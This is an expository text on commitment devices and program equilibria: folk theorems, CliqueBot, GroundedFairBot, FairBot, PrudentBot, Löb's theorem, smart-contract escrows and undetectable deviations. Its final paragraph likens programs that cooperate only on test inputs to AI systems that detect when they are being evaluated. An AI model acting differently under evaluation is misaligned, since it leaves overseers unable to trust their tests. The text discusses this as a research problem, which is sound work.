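The proof also extends to more than two players. If one player names a different plan, the others punish that player together, using a jointly controlled lottery to coordinate their actions. This can hold the player to a lower payoff than if each of the others randomised separately.

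In the threshold game, a joint plan can determine who pays. In the earlier example, three people have a project that needs two pledges of $10 and is worth $15 to each of them. When they randomised separately under an assurance contract, each expected to gain $3.75. They can instead use a joint plan to pick two of the three at random to pay. The project then always goes ahead, and each person expects to gain $8.33. Similarly, the 25 voters could draw lots to choose the 13 who have to vote. However, one person who names a different plan can block the project, and the theorem doesn't cover how people would come to name the same one.

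### When players have private information

Commitments can also help players who know different things, sometimes just by letting them communicate. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. One player lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at home. They can't talk, each must choose one place to go, and digging takes both of them. Without commitment devices, they can dig it up at most two thirds of the time.

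Each player can choose between two devices. The stubborn device always stays at home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home, and the flexible one if not. They now always meet at the treasure, because each player's choice of device reveals what that player knows.

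These two players want the same thing, but players whose interests conflict may want to mislead each other. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) determined which payoffs players can achieve in equilibrium when they make conditional commitments after learning their private information. Each player must expect, given what that player knows, at least the payoff the others could hold them to. The payoffs must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player would gain by pretending to have different information.

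*Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* extends this work to games in which each player's information is only about their own payoffs and the same punishment works whatever that information is. These games include public good games, which is useful because contributors rarely know how much a project is worth to each other.

Incentive compatibility rules out some agreements that would benefit everyone. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes this restriction by adding devices that can truthfully and verifiably reveal a player's information only if the other player has chosen a certain device. The paper proves that any feasible payoffs can then be reached in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

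An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), works through an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country A offers B a share, and if B refuses, they fight. The territory is worth 1, the winner takes all of it, and war reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. B has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. B knows whether its army is strong, but A knows only that there is a 60% chance that it is.

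A strong B would get 0.5 on average from a war, and a weak B would get 0.1. If A offers 0.5, B always accepts, and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, only a weak B accepts, but A gets 0.54 on average. So A offers 0.1, and a strong B goes to war.

B could prove its strength by admitting A's inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which A would then attack. Even without an attack, B would gain nothing by admitting them, because A would offer only the 0.5 that B can expect from a war.

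Conditional disclosure solves this problem. B commits to admitting the inspectors only if A commits to offering a share equal to B's chance of winning, and to leaving the weak point alone. There is then no war, and everyone gains:

| | Without devices | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weak B | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, on average | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Under Forges's conditions this agreement is impossible, because a weak B would claim to be strong in order to get 0.6 instead of 0.2.

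Conditional disclosure is needed here only because B can't reveal its strength without also revealing its weak point. If B could reveal its strength alone, a strong B that gained even slightly from doing so would do it unconditionally, and A would conclude that a silent B was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect similar problems for AI agents, which might have to share their source code to prove one fact about themselves, exposing other facts that an opponent could exploit.

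A condition on disclosure could also be circular, if each party waited for the other to disclose first. Their devices avoid this as those of Kalai and colleagues do, by responding to the other player's device. In a larger group, if one player chooses the wrong device, the others share their information with one another but not with that player, because some punishments work only on an uninformed player.

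If the devices are computer programs, anyone who reads a program to check its conditions may also find the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the information in a separate module, or putting copies of the agents in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices had decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 could meet.

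Their theorem and that of Kalai and colleagues also depend on exact matching. A device cooperates only with the specific devices in the equilibrium and punishes any other, even one that would have taken the same actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also constructed programs that base their decisions on what the other programs would do, which brings back the risk of an endless loop.

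## Programs that cooperate if the other program cooperates

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the others and outputs an action in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different program if the others keep theirs.

Each of Kalai and colleagues' devices comes with a table of its responses to every other device. A program has no such table, so a program that implements "I cooperate if you cooperate" needs a procedure that always reaches an answer. It can compare the other program's source code with its own, run the other program, or search for a proof of what the other program will do. Each method can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and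 a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1.

### Comparing source code

The simplest of these programs cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's source code = this source code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard, who wrote on metagames) in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned the idea into a general theorem. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

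If Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 0, so he has no reason to switch. The two neighbours used the same idea when each signed a paper that took effect only if the other had signed an identical one.

A program can reproduce its own source code without storing a full copy, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Such a program, called a *quine*, rebuilds its text from a template. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer holds both programs as files, and each program only has to test whether the two files are equal. He credits the underlying idea to John von Neumann, who pointed out in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

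Tennenholtz's theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. It states that the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly those that they could produce by each choosing a strategy separately, and that give everyone at least the minmax payoff. In the proof, all players submit the same program, which contains an agreed plan and instructions for punishing each player:

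```
for each other player i, in order:
    if player i's program differs from this one:
        do my part in punishing i, and stop
do my part in the agreed plan
```

Players can still have different roles, because what a program does can depend on which player it is acting for. The 25 voters could all submit the same program, which names the 13 who must vote. If one of the 13 submitted a different program, the other 24 programs would have their voters stay at home, and the proposal would fail.

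The agreed plan can include randomising, but each program randomises separately. So in the game where two players each choose to fight or relinquish, the players can't use the shared coin toss that the commitment folk theorem allows.

Tennenholtz also had to make sure every program reached a decision. He allowed only programs without loops, which always stop, and assumed a very bad payoff for anyone who submits a faulty program. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) allows general programs but reduces the players' payoffs the longer the computation takes. Its folk theorem also covers plans in which the players randomise together.

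CliqueBot's weakness is that harmless differences end cooperation. If Bill's copy has an extra space at the end of a line, the texts differ, so both programs defect, and Rose and Bill get 0 although neither tried to cheat. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave a second example in Filan's episode *49* (2026) of the podcast AXRP. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs defect against each other even though the rules look equivalent.

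A program could ignore spaces, or include a list of other programs it accepts. But its programmer would have to think of every acceptable variant in advance, and Barasz and colleagues warn of something like war between incompatible cliques of programs. Looser checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

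Source comparison works well if the players can talk first and agree on one text, as people do when they sign a contract. It is much less suitable for programs that different people write at different times for complicated tasks.

### Running the other program

A program that responds to what its opponent does, instead of how its opponent is written, would not be affected by an extra space. The obvious way to build one is to run the opponent and copy the result:

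```
CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if Rose and Bill both submit CopyBot, Rose's program runs Bill's, which runs Rose's, and so on, so neither ever produces an action.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small chance of cooperating without running anything:

```
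GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each still runs the other, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program that ran it copies that move, and so does each earlier program in the chain. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty for any *e* above zero.

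A chain contains exactly *n* programs with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*n*−1), so its average length is 1/*e*, counting the program the player submitted. If *e* is 0.01, the average is 100, though about 0.7% of chains contain more than 500 programs.

To find when this is an equilibrium, suppose Rose submits GroundedFairBot and Bill submits a program that defects with probability *q*. Rose's program defects only if it runs Bill's program and the simulation defects, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)*q*. In this game, Bill gains 3 when Rose cooperates and loses 1 when he cooperates himself, so his average payoff is

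3 × (1 − (1 − *e*)*q*) − (1 − *q*) = 2 − (2 − 3*e*)*q*.

Bill would get 2 by never defecting. Defecting doesn't raise his payoff as long as 2 − 3*e* is at least zero, so *e* can be at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a version of the game in which every payoff is 1 higher.

This calculation assumes that Bill's program defects as often in a simulation as in the real game. Both runs receive the same input, the source code of Rose's program, so his program can't distinguish them.

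The choice of *e* is a trade-off between running time and protection against defectors:

| *e* | Average chain between two copies | Payoff against a program that always defects | That program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 2 |

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. The last program in a chain of simulations acts as if it were playing the first round, and each earlier program responds to the action of the program it simulates, as if that action had been played in the previous round. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way if they depend only on the opponent's last action.

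Simulation is also practical when a program is hard to understand. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that a large neural network may be too opaque for anyone to prove what it will do, but another program can still run it.

### Cheating at random

One simulation is not always enough to deter cheating. In a game from Cooper and colleagues, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, who then receives $6. The second player can keep all $6, or return $4 and keep $2. Both players are better off if the second returns $4 than if the first never sends the money.

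Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's once, and sends the money if the simulated program returns $4. The second player can submit a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. The first player then sends the money with probability 3/4, and the second player keeps an average of $3 when the money is sent. The second player therefore averages $2.25, which is more than the $2 from always being fair.

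If the first player's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, the second player can't gain by cheating. A second player who is greedy with probability *q* gets (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) on average, which is never more than 2. The second player's program can return the $4 without simulating anything, so the programs won't simulate each other endlessly.

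### More than two players

GroundedFairBot runs into trouble when there are three players and each program simulates both of the others. Every program that doesn't cooperate outright starts two more, each of which may start another two. Let *f* be the probability that this process ever stops. It stops if the program cooperates at once, or if both simulations stop, so

*f* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*².

If *e* is below 1/2, the program reaches a decision with probability *e*/(1 − *e*), which is about 11% when *e* is 0.1.

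In some games, each program can avoid this by simulating just one of the others, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player who cooperates gives everyone 1, and each player who defects keeps 2. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate, but a lone defector gets 4. Suppose one player defects with probability *q* and the other two submit programs that simulate a random player. Each program then defects with probability *q*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*), which includes the chance that it simulates the other program and that program has copied the defector. On average, the defector gains *q* by defecting and loses 2*q*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) because the other two may defect, so cooperation is an equilibrium if *e* is at most 1/3.

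This works because the players punish a defector by defecting, and they don't need to know who defected first. Other games require a more precise punishment. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, two partners can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to the others. The third player, an umpire, can do nothing or fine one partner 3 and give it to the other. Everyone gets 6 if both partners cooperate and the umpire does nothing. A partner who defects alone gets 11, or 8 after a fine, which is still more than 6. If the other partner defects too, the fined partner gets 5, so cheating is no longer profitable.

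The umpire therefore has to fine whoever defected first. But a partner that defects in the umpire's simulation may only be punishing the other partner. Cooper and colleagues prove that GroundedFairBot and related programs can't sustain cooperation in this game.

Their solution is to give each program control over how far its simulations go:

1. A program starts with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. It counts how many come before the first number below *e*, and calls this count *T*.
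2. If *T* is zero, it acts at once, without simulating anything.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, with some numbers removed from the start of the list. The simulated programs then get a smaller count.
4. It treats the results as the history of *T* earlier rounds and chooses an action accordingly.

The count falls with every level of simulation, so the process always ends. The umpire's program also gets a full history and can fine the first partner to defect. A partner who defects with probability *q* gains 5*q* and loses 6*q*(1 − *e*), so cooperation is an equilibrium if *e* is below 1/6.

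The average running time would still be infinite for small *e*, because the number of simulations grows so quickly with *T*. But most of the simulations are duplicates. With *n* players, each earlier round has only *n* different simulations, so a program that stores and reuses its results has a finite average running time.

### What simulation can't achieve

How much these programs can achieve depends on whether they all receive the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where they do. Any payoffs that the players could reach with a joint plan, and that give each player more than their minmax payoff, are possible in equilibrium. The shared random numbers also let the programs coordinate on something like a coin toss, which Tennenholtz's programs can't do.

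If each program has its own random numbers, simulation can achieve less than source comparison. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore punish a third, so Tennenholtz's theorem implies that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

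Suppose that pirate 1 submits a program that defects if a certain random number is below 0.75. Pirate 2's program simulates this with pirate 2's random numbers, and pirate 3's program does so with pirate 3's. Each therefore detects the cheating with a probability of at most 3/4, and they do so independently. Both hire lawyers with a probability of at most 9/16. In the remaining 7/16 of cases, pirate 1 gets 14 if the program defects and 10 if it cooperates, or 13 on average. Pirate 1's average payoff is then at least

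(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others responded by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 would still average at least 10.66.

More elaborate simulations don't solve this. Cooper and colleagues prove that, excluding programs that punish others by running forever, no programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates if the programs have separate random numbers and use one another's code only by running it. A program that compares source code doesn't have this problem, because any change to pirate 1's program is visible in the text, even if the changed program happens to cooperate this time.

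The limitation doesn't affect games in which each player's action changes every player's payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of what the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs is one such game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. In these games, separate random numbers are enough to reach any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing strategies separately, as long as each player gets more than their minmax payoff. Nobody has yet determined exactly which equilibria simulation can produce in other games.

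### Searching for a proof

A program can also work out what its opponent will do without running it. Barasz and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = cooperate:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs are in *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express statements such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "this statement has a proof".

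If everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent can therefore get a payoff of at most 2, from mutual cooperation. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that FairBots always cooperate with each other, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof. The result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with that rule, but mutual defection seems to be consistent with it too.

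It relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □*P* means "*P* has a proof in Peano arithmetic".

**Löb's theorem.** If Peano arithmetic proves □*P* → *P* ("if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true"), then it proves *P*.

Löb showed that a sound system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove. This is surprising because it seems that such a system should be able to prove this about any statement.

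The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose *L* has a proof. Peano arithmetic can then prove both *L* and that *L* has a proof. Together these give a proof of *P*, so *P* is true by the theorem's assumption. So if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true, which is equivalent to *L*. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so *L* does have a proof, and therefore *P* does too.

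Now suppose Rose and Bill have each written a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let *A* be the statement that Rose's program cooperates with Bill's, and *B* the statement that Bill's cooperates with Rose's. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □*B* → *A*, and □*A* → *B*. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two parts of line 1.
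3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. *A* and *B*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both programs can therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate. The derivation depends only on what the programs do, so extra spaces and reordered conditions make no difference. The two FairBots don't have to use the same axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough for this argument.

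Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement does have a proof.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and give the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The host may technically be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus's cooperation.

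Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second test:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(PrudentBot) = cooperate
    and there is a proof that opponent(DefectBot) = defect:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

DefectBot is a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second test and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no other program can exploit it. PrudentBot needs a test that involves a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this general kind looks only for proofs about how its opponent treats it, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with unconditional cooperators.

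PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic for the first test and adds its consistency as an axiom for the second.

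No program does best against every possible opponent, because for any program, somebody could write another that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be the best of its kind, but found several obstacles. One is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot.

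### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as described so far, are not programs that anyone could run. If no proof exists, a search through every possible proof never ends. A real program has to stop somewhere, for example after checking all proofs of up to *k* symbols. Critch and colleagues call this version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it also goes by the name DupocBot:

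```
DupocBot(opponent):
    check every proof of up to k symbols
    if one proves that opponent(DupocBot) = cooperate:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

A limit on proof length seems to prevent two copies of such a program from cooperating. To prove that the other copy will cooperate, each copy has to prove that the other's search for a proof will succeed. If its proof had to contain the proof that the other copy finds, it would have to be longer than that proof, which would in turn have to be longer than the proof it contained, and so on.

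Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that this is not a problem for large enough *k*. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for families of statements, one for each value of *k*. If the axioms prove, for all large *k*, that the *k*-th statement is true if it has a proof of up to *k* symbols, then it has a proof of that length for every *k* above some threshold. The same argument covers every large *k*, so a proof for a particular *k* doesn't have to reproduce the search. It mainly has to include the number *k*, which takes few symbols even when *k* is large. For example, a limit of a billion symbols can be written in ten digits.

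Two copies of DupocBot therefore cooperate if *k* is large enough. But the theorem proves only that a threshold exists, not its value, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with *k*. Barasz and colleagues accepted that searching for proofs might take impossibly long, and presented their results as evidence that robust cooperation between programs is possible, not that it is practical.

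### Swapping cooperation and defection

The outcome can be hard to predict even when both programs are only a few lines long. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) lists ten open problems about such programs. One concerns DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of up to *k* symbols that its opponent defects.

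*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) solved this problem. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1.

The proof swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" wherever they occur. The two actions are only labels in the proof system, and its axioms treat them alike, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and vice versa. Swapping the labels in both programs in a match therefore leaves each program's proof search succeeding or failing as before, but makes each program take the opposite action.

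Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the match between them stays the same. If both programs cooperated, the swap would make both defect in that same match, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out mutual defection, so one program must cooperate while the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. This holds for every *k*.

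The swap also determines what happens when CupodBot meets a copy of itself. Two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, so two CupodBots defect. For large *k*, these are the payoffs of the program on the left:

| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

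Although CupodBot cooperates by default, both players do worse when they both use it. Two CupodBots are also not in equilibrium, because one player could switch to DupocBot and get 3 instead of 0.

Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to correct one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They proved that for large *k* the program defects against every opponent, including one that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had stated that it would cooperate with that opponent. A proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement, because its condition would then be false. The program would find this proof and defect, so the statement "this program defects" is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem it therefore has one, whoever the opponent is.

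Duclaux and colleagues checked all of their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines are used to prove that if a statement has a short proof, there is also a reasonably short proof that it has one. Critch's theorem depends on this fact, and Critch had assumed a stronger version of it. The programs' searches would take far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved each outcome instead.

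### When a search fails

Twelve programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, can be paired in 78 ways, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 pairings. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how many symbols it takes to prove that a search fails.

Löb's theorem helps when cooperation depends on a search that succeeds. When it depends on a search that fails, one has to prove that there is no suitable proof of up to *k* symbols, and this may itself take more than *k* symbols. To show that it sometimes must, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it will defect, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would therefore amount to a proof that the program defects, and the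 search would have found it if it were no longer than *k* symbols.

One of the nine undecided pairings sets DupocBot against a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the program finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove in *k* symbols that the program cooperates, but this requires proving that a search through proofs of up to *k* symbols fails. If it can't, DupocBot defects while the other program cooperates.

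If DupocBot could find such a proof, there would also be a proof of about *k* symbols that the axioms lead to no contradiction within about *k* symbols. Logicians know that every statement of this kind has a proof, but they don't know whether one that short exists.

The same question arises for PrudentBot, whose second test requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is another PrudentBot, it must prove that the opponent's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail. If proofs can be any length, the extra axiom is enough to prove this. If both tests have a limit of *k* symbols, two copies of PrudentBot cooperate when the proof fits within the limit, and otherwise both defect and get 0.

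## What a real contract must observe and enforce

A program game assumes that somebody runs each player's program exactly as submitted and carries out the action it outputs. Real players rarely have anyone to do this. But two players can reach the same outcome with a smart contract that never reads their programs, as long as it can hold their money and observe what they did.

### An escrow that burns deposits

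Suppose Rose and Bill are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a smart contract invites each of them to lock up a deposit of *d*. If only one does so in time, the contract returns that deposit and they play as usual. If both do, the contract becomes active. It then burns the deposit of anyone who defects, by sending the money to an address that nobody controls, and returns the deposit of anyone who cooperates. One player's payoffs under an active contract are:

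| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 − *d* | −*d* |

Without the deposit, defecting would gain a player 1 whatever the other did. Any *d* above 1 therefore makes cooperation strictly dominant.

In other versions of the game, the two gains may differ. Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting alone and *S* from cooperating alone. Cooperation is strictly dominant if

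*d* > *T* − *R* and *d* > *P* − *S*.

Both conditions matter. If a lone cooperator lost 4 instead of 1, a deposit of 2 would still deter defection against a cooperator, but not against a defector. Mutual defection would remain an equilibrium, in which both players would also lose their deposits.

With the usual payoffs and *d* above 1, a player whose partner signs gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If the partner doesn't sign, both get 0 either way. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, but neither player signing is also an equilibrium. If both sign and cooperate, the contract burns nothing, and the players' only cost is having their money tied up for a while.

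The contract could instead pay a defector's deposit to the other player. The deposit would still have to exceed 1, because a player facing a defector would get *d* − 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, as two defectors would swap deposits. But each player would then profit from making the other look like a defector, a motive they don't have if the contract burns the deposit.

### One contract or two programs

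The escrow and a pair of programs that read each other can both make cooperation an equilibrium, but they work differently.

| | Shared escrow | Programs that read each other |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The players agree on one text | Each player writes a program |
| What the code reads | Deposits and actions | The other program's source code |
| Who executes it | The blockchain's computers | Whoever runs the two programs |
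| Effect on the action | Makes defection too expensive | Chooses the action |

Parties usually need to talk to agree on one text. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office that stocks many contracts. A sale happens only if both sign the same one, which is unlikely if they can't talk and fairly likely if they can. It may not matter whether signing counts as one commitment or two. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that several conditional commitments, each made by one party, can be equivalent to a single unconditional commitment that needs everyone's consent.

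The escrow also works for players whose code nobody can usefully read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why neural networks are hard to use in program games. A network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour, so feeding one network's parameters into another takes a lot of computation and has no clear meaning. The paper proposes that players write their strategies as source code instead. The escrow avoids the problem because it depends only on the players' actions, but it then needs a way to determine what those actions were.

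### Observing the action

If the action is a payment or transfer on the same blockchain, the contract can check it directly. Often the contract can also carry out the action itself, for example by collecting two coins and swapping them, in which case it needs no deposits. For anything else, the contract depends on outside reporters, such as the arbitrators and oracles in the Bitcoin schemes.

Reporters make mistakes. Suppose they catch a defector with probability *q* and wrongly accuse a cooperator with probability *f*. Defecting then raises a player's expected loss by (*q* − *f*)*d*, so cooperation is dominant only if

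*d* > 1/(*q* − *f*).

A larger deposit can make up for weak detection, but players then lose more when they are falsely accused. When both players cooperate, each expects 2 − *fd*, and signing is worthwhile only if this is above 0. If *q* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05, a deposit of 1.2 is enough, and each player expects to lose only 0.06 to false accusations. If *q* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.4, the deposit has to exceed 10 and each player would expect to lose more than 4, so neither should sign. A suitable deposit exists only if *f* is less than two thirds of *q*.

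The contract also needs a rule for when no report arrives. If it burns deposits by default, a player who can block messages can destroy the other's money. If it returns them by default, a defector can escape the penalty by keeping the evidence out until the deadline.

### Running the code that was shown

Anyone can read a smart contract's code, and the blockchain's computers all run the same copy. This assurance is weaker if somebody can upgrade the contract, as the audit of Oak Network found. The code may also do something its programmers didn't intend. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, describe The DAO, a venture capital fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited unintended behavior in its code to take more than four million ether, then worth about $60 million. No single party could have changed the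 contract, but enough of Ethereum's community acted together to override it by changing the blockchain's rules, which undid the theft. Some users rejected the change, and the currency split in two.

Programs that run elsewhere need some other guarantee. One is *remote attestation*, where a secure processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running. The other party must then trust the processor's manufacturer. Another is a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular output. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that such proofs made neural networks 10 to 20 times slower and could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Most real systems therefore relied on monitoring and penalties.

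Even a guarantee that the right program is running may not be enough, because the program's inputs matter too. Sun and colleagues give the example of two cars at a junction, where a shared signal tells each driver to go fast, take care or stop. If one driver is told to stop and the other to take care, the second gets a payoff of 6 by obeying and 7 by going fast. A commitment to destroy more than 1 unit of that payoff after disobeying removes the incentive to go fast. The cars could instead inspect each other's programs and follow the signal only if the programs match. But an owner might alter a car so that it mistakes "take care" for "go fast". The programs would still match, and the owner would get 7.

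### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when players can see only part of each other's programs. In their model, a program receives a belief about the other program instead of that program's source code, and several different programs may produce the same belief. A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whichever action they want.

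**Theorem.** If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

To see why, suppose two programs lead to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. One player would then gain by changing their action while the other's stayed the same. That player can switch to a program that takes the better action but looks identical to the old one. The other program receives the same input, so it acts as before, and the player who switched gains. The two programs were therefore not in equilibrium. Conversely, if two actions are an equilibrium of the original game, programs that always take them are in equilibrium, however little the players can see.

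In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The result holds even if only one player can deviate undetected, because that player will always defect and the other then does best to defect too.

Testing a program without reading it may not solve this problem. Suppose Bill can test Rose's program on a thousand inputs of his choice. Rose can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters this only if a program can't distinguish the real game from a test, and compare the problem to AI systems that detect when someone is evaluating them.

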